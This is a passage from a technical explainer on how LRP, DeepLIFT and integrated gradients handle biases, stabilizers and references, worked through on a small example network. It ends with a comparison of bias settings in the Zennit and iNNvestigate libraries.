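where k runs over the inputs of unit j. The fractions now sum to 1 without the bias, so the inputs receive everything. Hidden unit 1 has weighted inputs of 2 and 2, so x1 and x2 each get half of its relevance of 6. Hidden unit 2 has weighted inputs of 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so x1 gets (2/1)·2 = 4 and x2 gets (−1/1)·2 = −2. The totals are 7 and 1.

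The price of the exact sum is that the denominator no longer shrinks together with the relevance. A bias can keep a unit active, with plenty of relevance to pass on, when its weighted inputs nearly cancel. In hidden unit 2 this happens whenever x1 and x2 are nearly equal. The following scores are for x1 = 2:

| x2 | Output | Bias kept | Bias dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 10.7 | (6, 5.7) | (25.3, −14.6) |
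| 2.1 | 11.3 | (6, 6.3) | (−14.6, 25.9) |

At x2 = 1.9, the weighted inputs of hidden unit 2 sum to 0.1 while its relevance is 1.1, so the rule multiplies each contribution by 11. At x2 = 2.1, they sum to −0.1, but the bias keeps the unit active. The negative denominator reverses the sign of both shares, so x1 receives negative relevance for raising hidden unit 2. At x2 = 2, the rule divides by zero. Both rows of scores satisfy conservation, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal these problems.

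Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) define LRP-0 in this form in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They trained a network of three fully connected layers on handwritten digits with uneven gray backgrounds, reaching 91% validation accuracy, and found that LRP-0 selected many irrelevant pixels. They attribute this to denominators near zero, which can produce very large relevance values. This explanation fits their formula, but keeping the bias in the denominator would prevent these large values in a ReLU network.

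**The bias can be spread evenly over the inputs** of each hidden unit, as in the b/V treatment of a linear classifier. Hidden unit 1 has a bias of −1 and two inputs, so each contribution changes from 2 to 1.5, and each input receives (1.5/3)·6 = 3. In hidden unit 2, the contributions become 2.5 and −0.5, and the shares are the same. In total, the two inputs receive 5.5 and 2.5. The denominator is the full weighted sum, including the bias, so near-cancellation among the inputs causes no problem here.

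However, the even split does not depend on how much each input contributed. If the example network had a third input with a weight of zero to both hidden units, that input would still receive a third of each bias's share. The scores would be 5.67, 2.67 and −0.33, so the third input would get a nonzero score even though it has no effect on the output. Changing the number of unused inputs would also change the scores of the useful ones. In a deeper network, the split can also assign relevance to inactive hidden units.

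**The bias can be kept as an extra input fixed at 1.** The features receive the same relevance as under LRP-0, but the user also sees the −1 and can check that 6 + 3 − 1 = 8. In a deep network, every layer needs a unit fixed at 1 that passes its value to the next, so that relevance assigned to a bias near the output can propagate back to the input layer and be included in the total. The explanation then includes an entry that isn't a feature of the data, and a heatmap has no pixel for it. A single entry for all biases also hides any cancellation among them, such as the −2 and +1 that sum to −1 here.

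Dropping the bias and spreading it both give relevances that sum to 8, but the relevance of x2 differs by a factor of 2.5 because the two methods use different conventions for dividing the biases' contribution between the inputs.

### The stabilizer's leak

The stabilizer that Bach and colleagues add to the denominator, epsilon, takes the same sign as the weighted sum. For a positive weighted sum, the rule is

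Ri = Σj zij / (zj + ε) · Rj

and the inputs of unit j together receive

Rj · (1 − (bj + ε) / (zj + ε))

The bias takes bj / (zj + ε) of the unit's relevance, and the stabilizer takes ε / (zj + ε). With epsilon set to 1 in the hidden layer, the denominators in the example rise from 3 and 2 to 4 and 3:

| | x1 | x2 | Bias | Stabilizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
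| Hidden unit 2 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Total | 4.33 | 2.33 | −0.83 | 2.17 | 8 |

The input scores sum to 6.67. The stabilizer removes 2.17 and the biases add 0.83, for a total leak of 1.33. In hidden unit 1 the two leaks cancel exactly, because its bias is −1 and epsilon is 1. Its inputs receive the full 6 that the unit had, so relevance appears to be conserved there.

Samek and colleagues connect this to the Taylor expansions behind LRP. For each unit, the epsilon rule corresponds to an expansion around a scaled-down copy of its inputs, with the scale factor ε / (zj + ε). The expansion does not assign the unit's value at that point to any input. For hidden unit 1, the factor is 1/4 and the point is (0.5, 0.25), where the weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so nothing is left over. For hidden unit 2, the point is (0.67, 0.33) and the weighted sum is 1.33, which is the combined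 leak of 0.67 + 0.67. As epsilon goes to zero, the point moves to the origin and only the bias is left unassigned.

A user can separate the leaks in the same way, by running the method again with a much smaller epsilon. With epsilon at 0.001, the stabilizer absorbs about 0.003 in the example, and the biases cause nearly all of the remaining gap of −1. The stabilizer still absorbs relevance if the bias is dropped from the denominators. With epsilon at 1, the scores are then 4.4 and 1.4, and the stabilizer absorbs 2.2.

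The stabilizer limits the very large relevance values that dropping the bias causes. For the input (2, 1.9), it raises the denominator of hidden unit 2 from 0.1 to 1.1 and lowers the share of x1 from 22 to 2. But it does this by discarding 1 of the 1.1 in relevance that the hidden unit holds.

What counts as a small epsilon depends on the size of the weighted sums. With epsilon at 1 and no bias, a unit whose weighted sum is 10 passes on 91% of its relevance, while one at 0.1 passes on only 9%. Published settings vary widely. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 for the part of their model that read the questions, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to images of tissue, used 1 in the classification layer. A large value can be useful because it removes relevance from units with weak or contradictory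 inputs. Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for the upper layers partly because it makes the explanation sparser. The removed relevance is lost from the total, however, so the attributions no longer sum exactly to the output.

### Rules that separate positive and negative contributions

Bach and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids the stabilizer. It divides the positive contributions by their own sum and the negative contributions by theirs, so that the two can't cancel in a denominator. In the notation of Samek and colleagues,

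Ri = Σj (α · zij⁺ / zj⁺ − β · zij⁻ / zj⁻) · Rj, with α − β = 1

where plus and minus mark the positive and negative parts, and the two sums include the bias. (The 2015 paper writes a plus sign before β and requires α + β = 1, so its β has the opposite sign.)

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the positive-only rule, or z-plus, which Samek and colleagues suggest as a first choice for the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network. In hidden unit 1 of the example, the inputs contribute 2 each and the bias is negative, so each input receives 3 and the bias receives 0. In hidden unit 2, the positive contributions are 2 from x1 and 1 from the bias, so x1 receives (2/3)·2 = 1.33 and the bias receives 0.67. The final scores are 4.33 for x1 and 3 for x2, which sum to 7.33, and the bias's 0.67 makes up the rest of the total.

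Bach and colleagues describe the separated rule as one that does not leak relevance. It avoids the leak caused by the stabilizer, but their formula for the sum still contains the biases. With z-plus, only positive biases take relevance, so when the output is positive, the input scores can sum to less than the output but never more. Z-plus also hides negative contributions. At (2, 1), x2 lowers hidden unit 2, but x2's score of 3 does not reflect this.

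Larger values of α and β bring negative evidence back into the scores, but they also increase the biases' share. With the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, the input scores in the example are 8.67 and 4, and the biases' share is −4.67. The input scores therefore sum to 12.67, while the output is 8.

Dropping the bias is much safer with z-plus than with LRP-0, because contributions of the same sign can't cancel. Without the bias, z-plus gives 5 and 3, which sum to 8. It fails only if a unit has no positive contributions from its inputs. At (0, 0.5), hidden unit 2 is active only because of its bias, so its relevance can't be passed to any input. The version with α = 2 and β = 1 also needs every unit to have a negative contribution. Hidden unit 1 has none without its bias, so if a program counts the empty negative part as zero, the inputs receive 12 instead of 6.

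The gamma rule is a compromise that keeps the negative contributions but multiplies the positive ones by 1 + γ. With γ = 1 and the biases included, the scores in the example are 5.03 and 3.03. Their sum of 8.06 is close to 8 only because the shares assigned to the two biases, −0.86 and 0.80, nearly cancel. As γ grows, the rule approaches z-plus.

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* analyzes both rules with the biases left out of the denominators, so that each layer conserves relevance exactly. It asks how large the scores can get when their sum is fixed. For an output relevance of 1 and t layers, it proves for the separated rule that

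- the positive scores sum to at most 2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t, and
- the negative scores sum to at least −2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1).

Neither limit depends on the network's weights, but both grow quickly with depth. With β = 1 and ten layers, the positive scores could reach about 524,000 while the total remains 1. Real networks may stay far below that, and the bound is loose when β is 0, because then there are no negative scores and the positive ones sum to exactly 1. LRP-0 without the bias has no such limit, since its denominators can be arbitrarily close to zero.

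The same work tested the rules on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three image classifiers by removing parts of each image, most relevant first, and tracking how the prediction changed. Explanations got worse when β was too high or γ too low, both of which give more weight to negative contributions. All the settings conserve relevance, so checking the sum would not have identified the bad ones.

### Relative LRP

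Nyiri and Gibaru try to avoid small denominators by not dividing by the weighted sum at all. In their method, Relative LRP or R-LRP, the share that unit i receives from unit j is

(1 / Mj) · wij · ai · Rj

where Mj is the number of inputs to unit j. The bias doesn't appear in the formula and affects the scores only through the activations. In layers that are not fully connected, the method also scales each unit's total by the fraction of the next layer's units that it feeds. There is no epsilon, α, β or γ to tune.

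According to Nyiri and Gibaru, R-LRP satisfies conservation up to a multiplicative factor. In the example, the hidden units receive (1/2)·2·3·8 = 24 and (1/2)·1·2·8 = 8. From these, x1 receives 24 + 8 = 32 and x2 receives 24 − 4 = 20. The scores sum to 52, which is 6.5 times the output. At the input (4, 2), they sum to 501.5, which is 29.5 times the output of 17.

The factor therefore changes with the input, which makes the claim very weak, because any nonzero sum of scores equals a nonzero output up to some factor. R-LRP would conserve relevance in a more useful sense if the factor were the same for every unit, but the inputs of hidden unit 1 receive twice its relevance, and the inputs of hidden unit 2 receive half of its relevance.

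This also changes the ratio between features. Without the division by zj, strongly active units count for more than they do in LRP-0. Rescaling the R-LRP scores to sum to 8 gives 4.92 and 3.08, so x1 gets 1.6 times the score of x2, compared with twice under LRP-0.

Residual networks need an exception. Their skip connections carry a layer's input past several layers and add it back in, so each block has two paths, whose scores can have very different scales. Adding these scores directly produces visible artifacts in the heatmap. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each path so that its scores have the same sum at the beginning and end of the block. This restores conservation within the block, but it again requires dividing by a sum that can be small.

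Their experiments test the order of the scores. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each image, blacked out the rest, and measured how often a small convolutional network still recognized the digit. When they ranked pixels by the absolute value of their R-LRP scores, the top 5% were enough for more than 98% accuracy on every digit. Multiplying all the scores for an image by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the missing factor doesn't affect this test. But someone who wants to read the scores as amounts of the output, as in the insurance example, would have to rescale them for each prediction, and such rescaling would make the scores of almost any method add up.

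## DeepLIFT and the choice of reference

LRP has trouble with biases because each bias is part of the weighted sum that the rule divides up. DeepLIFT instead divides up the difference between the sum's value on the input and its value on the reference. The bias is the same in both, so it cancels.

### Multipliers

Write a for a unit's activation on the input, a′ for its activation on the reference, and Δa for a − a′. DeepLIFT's central quantity is the multiplier, which is the contribution of one change to another, divided by the first change. It resembles a derivative, but for a change of finite size. Shrikumar and colleagues compute multipliers with three rules:

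- Linear rule: from an activation ai to a weighted sum zj, the multiplier is the weight wij.
- Rescale rule: from a weighted sum zj to the activation aj, the multiplier is Δaj / Δzj.
- Chain rule: multiply the multipliers along each path from a feature to the output, then add up the paths.

A feature's score is its multiplier times its change, xi − x′i. In the example network, with (0, 0) as the reference, the hidden units change as follows:

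| | At (0, 0) | At (2, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, weighted sum | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Unit 1, activation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 2, weighted sum | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 2, activation | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The Rescale multipliers are therefore 3/4 and 1. Each feature reaches the output through both hidden units, so the chain rule gives

multiplier of x1 = 2·(3/4)·1 + 1·1·1 = 2.5

multiplier of x2 = 2·(3/4)·2 + 1·1·(−1) = 2

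Multiplying by the changes of 2 and 1 gives scores of 5 and 2, which sum to f(x) − f(x′) = 8 − 1 = 7.

If a weighted sum hardly changes between the two runs, the Rescale rule divides one tiny number by another. The ratio then approaches the slope of the activation function, so a program can use the slope instead. LRP without the bias in its denominator has no such substitute when that denominator is near zero.

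### Where the biases cancel

Summation-to-delta holds because the sum of each unit's change times its multiplier to the output is the same in every layer. At the output unit the multiplier is 1, so this sum is f(x) − f(x′).

Passing through an activation function does not change the total. The Rescale rule scales each unit's multiplier by Δaj / Δzj, and the new multiplier applies to Δzj instead of Δaj, so the product of multiplier and change stays the same for each unit.

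The biases come in at the weighted sums. On the input and on the reference, unit j computes

zj = Σ wij·ai + bj

z′j = Σ wij·a′i + bj

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Δzj = Σ wij·Δai

This is the step where bj cancels. The changes in the layer below account for the whole of Δzj, with nothing left over. If mj is the multiplier from zj to the output, then

Σj mj·Δzj = Σj mj·(Σi wij·Δai) = Σi (Σj wij·mj)·Δai

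The expression in the last pair of brackets is the multiplier that the chain rule assigns to unit i, so the total for the lower layer equals the total for the upper one. Repeating the argument down to the input layer gives

sum of the scores = f(x) − f(x′)

The proof assumes only that the network is built from weighted sums and activation functions that each take one input. Convolutions, average pooling, and the additions in skip connections (with weights of 1) are all weighted sums.

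### What the biases still do

Shrikumar and colleagues write that DeepLIFT "never assigns importance to bias terms". Biases receive no score of their own, but they still affect the scores DeepLIFT reports, because they set the output at the reference and determine where each ReLU switches on. In the next table, only the bias of hidden unit 1 changes, while the input stays at (2, 1) and the reference at (0, 0).

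| Bias of unit 1 | Multiplier of unit 1 | f(x′) | f(x) | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 14 | (6, 3) | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | (6, 3) | 9 |
| −1 | 3/4 | 1 | 8 | (5, 2) | 7 |
| −3 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | (3, 0) | 3 |

In the first two rows the unit is active in both runs, so the bias raises both outputs by the same amount and the scores don't change. In the last two rows the unit is inactive at the reference. Part of the inputs' effect then only raises the weighted sum to zero, which doesn't change the output, so the multiplier falls below 1. With a bias of −3, x2 scores zero because its positive effect through unit 1 cancels its negative effect through unit 2.

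This treatment avoids the jump that gradient times input produces at the point where a ReLU switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the jump with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10. At x = 9.9, the output and the score for x are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but gradient times input assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT, with a reference of zero, assigns 0.1 to x. Shrikumar and colleagues found the same effect in networks trained on DNA sequences, where gradient times input gave unduly high scores to weak matches with the patterns the networks had learned to detect.

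### RevealCancel

The Rescale rule can hide a feature's effect when another feature cancels it. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that estimates heart attack risk as ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2). x1 stands for chest pain, and x2 for pain that gets worse with breathing, which makes a cardiac cause less likely. If both are 1, the output is 0, the same as at the all-zero reference. The Rescale multiplier is then zero and both features score zero, although x2 is the only reason the output isn't 0.9. In the multilayer networks that Dejl and colleagues examined, gradient-based methods neglected conflicts of this kind in an average of 49% of units.

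Shrikumar and colleagues' RevealCancel rule deals with this by separating the positive part of the change in a weighted sum, Δz⁺, from the negative part, Δz⁻. It measures the effect of each part twice, once when that part arrives first and once when it arrives after the other, and takes the average. For the positive part and an activation function g, this is

½·[g(z′ + Δz⁺) − g(z′)] + ½·[g(z) − g(z′ + Δz⁻)]

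The formula for the negative part swaps the plus and minus signs in the superscripts. Adding the two formulas cancels the intermediate values and leaves g(z) − g(z′), so RevealCancel preserves the sum. In the heart-attack unit, the scores become 0.45 and −0.45, which still add up to zero. Dejl and colleagues object that the rule underestimates cancelling features. The example supports this, since setting x2 to zero would raise the output by 0.9, twice what its score suggests.

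On the example network, RevealCancel gives the same attributions as Rescale, 5 and 2, because hidden unit 1 has no negative changes and hidden unit 2 stays active at all the intermediate values.

Rescale can be a better choice than RevealCancel. If a unit stays below its threshold because its inputs are only noise, Rescale assigns them zero contribution, while RevealCancel may assign them nonzero contributions because it considers the positive part alone. On the simulated DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got the cleanest results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. Captum's *DeepLift*, an implementation for PyTorch networks, supports only Rescale.

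### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reaches the same total without rules for individual layers. As a formula, the score of feature i is its change times its average gradient along the line:

(xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Sundararajan and colleagues prove completeness for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, apart from pathological cases. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling qualify. The proof requires no separate step for biases because it uses only the function the network computes.

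In the example, the gradient is (1, −1) on the first quarter of the line, where hidden unit 1 is off, and (3, 3) on the rest, so the scores are

x1: 2·(¼·1 + ¾·3) = 5

x2: 1·(¼·(−1) + ¾·3) = 2

DeepLIFT's multiplier of 3/4 for hidden unit 1 equals the fraction of the line on which that unit is active. This is because each weighted sum in a network with one hidden layer changes at a constant rate along the line, so Δaj / Δzj is exactly the average slope of the activation function. In a deeper network, the weighted sums in later layers usually change at varying rates, and DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can then disagree. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend treating them as distinct methods outside a narrow set of assumptions. In practice, their results are often close. Ancona and colleagues compared them on networks for digits, photographs and film reviews, and concluded that DeepLIFT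 is a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients, except in the one network that multiplied signals together.

Software averages the gradient over a limited number of steps, usually taking it at the end of each one. On the example this gives

| Steps | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 5.04 | 2.04 | 7.08 |
| Exact | 5 | 2 | 7 |

With a single step, the program uses only the gradient at the input, so the result is identical to gradient times input. With ten steps, eight of the ten points fall where hidden unit 1 is on, so the program estimates that the unit is on for 80% of the path instead of 75%. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the target, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. DeepLIFT has no such error, and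 it needs one run on the input, one on the reference, and one backward pass.

Integrating gradients along any path from the reference to the input satisfies completeness, but the scores depend on the path. In the example, moving x1 from 0 to 2 first and x2 afterward takes the output from 1 to 5 and then to 8, which gives x1 a score of 4 and x2 a score of 3. Moving x2 first gives 6 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

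### Products and operations without a rule

DeepLIFT's proof covers multiplication by a weight, because the weight is the same in both runs, but not multiplication of two signals that both depend on the input. Many recurrent networks multiply such signals, including LSTMs, which multiply a stored signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it is kept.

Ancona and colleagues' counterexample is

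h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2)

With the input (4, 2) and the reference (0, 0), the first factor goes from 0 to 3 while its weighted sum goes from −1 to 3, so its multiplier is 3/4. The second factor goes from 0 to 2 with a multiplier of 1. The output goes from 0 to 3·2 = 6.

Ancona and colleagues' version of DeepLIFT replaces the slope only at activation functions, and uses the ordinary derivative everywhere else. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the scores are

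x1: 4·(3/4)·2 = 6

x2: 2·1·3 = 6

The two attributions sum to 12, twice the target, because the method assigns the full product to each factor. Integrated gradients gives 3.75 and 2.25, which sum to 6, because the gradient for each factor is small near the start of the line, where the other factor is still small.

A rule for products can repair the sum. Shrikumar and colleagues included one in their 2016 version of DeepLIFT. Multiplying out the two factors shows that the change in u·v is

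u′·Δv + v′·Δu + Δu·Δv

The rule assigns each of the first two terms to one factor and splits the last term equally. The multiplier for u is then v′ + Δv/2, and for v it is u′ + Δu/2. In the counterexample, both inputs score 3, for a total of 6. The main text of the 2017 paper doesn't repeat this rule, and it lists recurrent networks as an open question. So whether DeepLIFT's sum holds for an LSTM depends on the version of the method. Ancona and colleagues advise against using their version on such networks.

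Max-pooling shows how an operation without a suitable rule can break additivity. The simplest approach is to give all the credit to the unit with the larger activation, as the ordinary gradient does. Suppose two units have activations of 0 and 1 on the reference, and 3 and 0 on the input. Their maximum rises by 2, from 1 to 3, but the gradient assigns 3 because the first unit's activation rose by 3. This couldn't happen in a ReLU network without biases and with an all-zero reference, because both reference activations would be zero. With biases, the reference activations can differ, so the unit with the larger activation on the input may not be the one with the larger activation on the reference.

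Writing the maximum as b + ReLU(a − b) solves this case. The Rescale rule then gives 2.25 to the first unit and −0.25 to the second, for a total of 2. The 2017 paper still leaves open how best to handle maximum operations. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies DeepLIFT to network traffic classifiers, therefore claims the usual sum only for "supported operations".

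### Equivalent networks with different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection to DeepLIFT and LRP. They argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Training can arrive at different weights for the same function depending on the initialization, and they see no reason for the attributions to differ as a result.

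Their counterexample consists of two networks that differ only in where a bias of −1 sits:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

In f the −1 comes after the first ReLU, and in g it comes before. For x1 of at least 1 this makes no difference, and for smaller x1 both networks output zero. At (3, 1) both output 1. Sundararajan and colleagues report these scores, with (0, 0) as the reference for the two methods that use one:

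| Method | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so DeepLIFT's multiplier there is 1/2, which halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In g, that input rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The threshold in g is inside the first ReLU, where it reduces only the contribution of x1, from 3 to 2. Each set of scores in the table sums to 1, so checking the totals can't reveal the difference.

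The scores in the LRP row come from dropping the bias from the denominator. If the bias is kept, LRP-0 equals gradient times input. Gradients depend only on the function, so this version gives (3, −1) for both networks. It is invariant here, but its scores sum to 2 when the output is 1.

Products raise the same problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) considers x1·x2·x3 with an output of 24 and an LRP rule that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, x3 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each, but x1 gets the 12 if the network computes x1·(x2·x3). DeepLIFT's 2016 product rule also splits the relevance equally when the reference is zero, while integrated gradients gives each input 8.

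The discrepancy can be much larger under LRP's positive-only rule. Suppose a unit receives 1 from a useful input, and someone adds two units that each output 99 in response to a useless input, one connected with a weight of 1 and the other with −1. Their effects cancel, so the output doesn't change, but the positive-only rule counts only the contributions of 1 and 99 and assigns 99% of the relevance to the useless input. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) used a similar construction on VGG19, an image classifier, and moved nearly all of the relevance to image regions disconnected from the output. In this example, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the useless input zero, because the two contributions share a multiplier and cancel. RevealCancel treats positive and negative contributions separately and, with an all-zero reference, gives the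 useless input about half of the total.

Defenders reply that these methods are supposed to depend on the network's structure. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents LRP's use of internal structure as a strength that helps it produce good explanations with one forward and one backward pass. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) grants that invariance is desirable if a network is viewed as a function, but it describes LRP and similar methods as explaining how messages pass through the network, which depends on its structure. It also recommends canonization, which means first rewriting the network in a standard form that computes the same function, for instance by merging consecutive linear operations.

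Canonization removes many accidental differences between implementations, but merging linear operations doesn't help with f and g, because a ReLU separates the two places where the bias can be added. A standard form would also have to specify which side of a ReLU a bias belongs on. The broader reply is reasonable if the goal is to learn how a particular network arrives at its output, but much weaker if the scores are meant to justify the output to someone else. If two insurers' models set the same premium for any given applicant, the insurers could hardly defend attributing different amounts to the applicant's age because one model applies a constant a layer earlier.

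### The price of a reference

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients remove the bias from the sum by comparing the input with something, and somebody has to choose what. In the example network at (2, 1), both methods give these scores:

| Reference | f(x′) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 8 |
| (−2, 1) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
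| (2, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every row satisfies completeness. The last two references have the same output, but all the credit goes to x1 with one and to x2 with the other. A feature with the same value in the input and the reference always scores zero.

The second and third rows show that requiring the reference to have zero output doesn't determine which reference to use either. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the reference should contain no signal. Their example is a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that a classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. If this picture were the reference, the explanation of an elephant photograph could include traces of the alteration. They prefer a black image, and note that an image of pure noise also contains no signal.

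*MambaLIFT* (2026), which adapts DeepLIFT to an image network called VMamba, measured how much the choice of reference matters. On 1,000 images, it compared the heatmaps from several references with those from an image of the mean color. The scores satisfied completeness for every reference, but the heatmaps differed substantially. Scores averaged over four noise images agreed better with the mean-color result than scores from a single noise image. Scores averaged this way sum to f(x) minus the network's average output on the references.

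Sometimes users can choose a reference based on the data. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA, they also tried shuffled copies of each sequence, which keep its letters but destroy the patterns, and averaged the results. For network traffic, *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* replaces the zero vector with an observed input. DeepLIFT suits such data because it runs the network only on the input and the reference. Integrated gradients also needs the network's gradients at points between them, where a yes-or-no field might be 0.4.

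Changing the biases can also change what the reference represents, even when its values stay the same. In the usual encoding of DNA, four zeros at a position stand for no letter. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted the average of the four weights at each position from those weights and added it to the bias. This leaves the output unchanged for every real sequence. But on an all-zero input, the first layer's weighted sums now equal their average over the four possible letters at each position, so the all-zero reference represents an average letter instead of no letter.

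*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that people who apply these methods to tissue images report which reference they used and whether the scores summed to the difference in predictions. It also recommends repeating the analysis with several references and comparing DeepLIFT with integrated gradients or with the effect of covering parts of the image. Repeating the analysis is more informative than checking the sum, because the scores from a blank reference patch and an average one can both sum correctly and still highlight different cells.

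## Bias settings in LRP software

Libraries implement the same LRP rule but treat the bias differently, so two people who apply the rule to the same network can get different sums. Five implementations, for Python, Julia and R, keep the bias in the denominator by default, at least for the basic rule. They differ in whether users can change this and in how they treat the bias under the other rules.

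The scores below for the example network were calculated by hand from code, documentation or rule definitions, not by running the programs. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations start from an output relevance of 8 and omit very small stabilizers.

### Zennit

Zennit computes LRP for PyTorch networks. Its rules for layers with weights accept the argument zero_params, which lists the parameters to replace with zero. The default, None, replaces nothing, so the bias stays in the denominator. Setting zero_params='bias' removes it. As Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains, a user can pass this argument to one rule or to a whole composite, which assigns rules to layers by type.

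Zennit piggybacks on PyTorch's gradient computation. PyTorch works backward from the output to compute gradients, and programmers can attach a hook to a layer, meaning a function that runs when the computation reaches that layer. Zennit's hook replaces the layer's gradient with relevance. In the code, Anders's *core.py* (2021), the hook for the basic rule takes four steps:

1. Run the layer again on its original input, with any parameters in zero_params replaced by zero.
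2. Divide the relevance from the layer above by the resulting weighted sums, plus the stabilizer.
3. Send these quotients backward through the layer's weights, as for an ordinary gradient.
4. Multiply the result by the layer's input.

In the hidden layer of the example network, the relevances from above are 6 and 2:

| Step | Default | zero_params='bias' |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weighted sums | 3 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
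| 2. Quotients | 6/3 = 2 and 2/2 = 1 | 6/4 = 1.5 and 2/1 = 2 |
| 3. Sent back to x1 | 1·2 + 1·1 = 3 | 1·1.5 + 1·2 = 3.5 |
| 3. Sent back to x2 | 2·2 − 1·1 = 3 | 2·1.5 − 1·2 = 1 |
| 4. Scores | (6, 3) | (7, 1) |

The setting changes only the weighted sums in step 1. Step 3 uses only the weights, because a constant has no gradient with respect to the input. The hook restores the original bias afterward, so the network's predictions stay the same. But Zennit's documentation warns that rules that modify parameters aren't safe when several threads use the same model at once, since one thread could run the network while another has changed its parameters.

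The documentation's examples start the backward pass with 1 at the chosen output, as one would for a gradient, instead of f(x). Because the example network's output is 8, its scores are then one eighth as large. They are (0.75, 0.375) by default, which sum to 1.125, and (0.875, 0.125) without the biases, which sum to 1. Comparing either sum with 8 gives a large gap that is due to the starting value, not the biases. The sum should be compared with the starting value instead. Starting with f(x) gives scores in the units of the prediction.

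Zennit's default stabilizer, epsilon, is 0.000001, which is far too small to matter in the example. Some users raise it to suppress weak contributions. Zennit normally adds epsilon to every denominator, but with clip=True it instead raises a denominator to epsilon only if its absolute value is smaller than epsilon. With epsilon at 1 in the hidden layer, adding it gives scores of 4.33 and 2.33, as calculated earlier, but clipping leaves them at 6 and 3 because both weighted sums already exceed 1. The norm_scale option multiplies epsilon by the typical size of the layer's outputs, so that one setting has a similar effect on layers with large and small sums.

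**Other rules.** Removing the biases restores the sum for most rules but not for all of them. The next table applies each rule to the hidden layer with Zennit's default parameters, and the basic rule to the output layer:

| Rule in the hidden layer | Default | Sum | zero_params='bias' | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | (6, 3) | 9 | (7, 1) | 8 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | (5.57, 3.02) | 8.59 | (6.33, 1.67) | 8 |
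| ZPlus | (4.33, 3) | 7.33 | (5, 3) | 8 |
| AlphaBeta, α = 2, β = 1 | (8.67, 4) | 12.67 | (10, 4) | 14 |

In the last row, removing the biases moves the sum further from 8, because hidden unit 1 then has no negative contribution to offset its doubled positive share.

Copying an example from the documentation can also change how a rule treats the bias. Zennit's *Writing Custom Rules* shows how to build a simple version of ZPlus for networks with positive inputs. The rule sets any parameter the user doesn't list to zero, and the example lists only the weights, so it drops the bias and gives (5, 3). The built-in ZPlus keeps the bias by default and gives (4.33, 3).

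With the Epsilon rule, `zero_params='bias'` is more useful for testing than for producing explanations. If the scores sum to the starting value with the biases removed but not with them included, the biases account for the gap. But the scores from the test run can be very large in magnitude when weighted inputs nearly cancel, as they do in the example network at (2, 1.9).

### iNNvestigate

Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!*, introduced a library for Keras, another Python framework, partly because the lack of reference implementations made attribution methods hard to compare. The library covers LRP, gradients, integrated gradients and several other methods. An LRP rule whose name ends in "IgnoreBias", or "IB" for short, leaves the bias out of the denominator, while the version without the suffix includes it. For the example network, the basic Z rule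 gives (6, 3) and its IgnoreBias version gives (7, 1). The positive-only rule, called A1B0 because α is 1 and β is 0, gives (4.33, 3) with the bias and (5, 3) without it.

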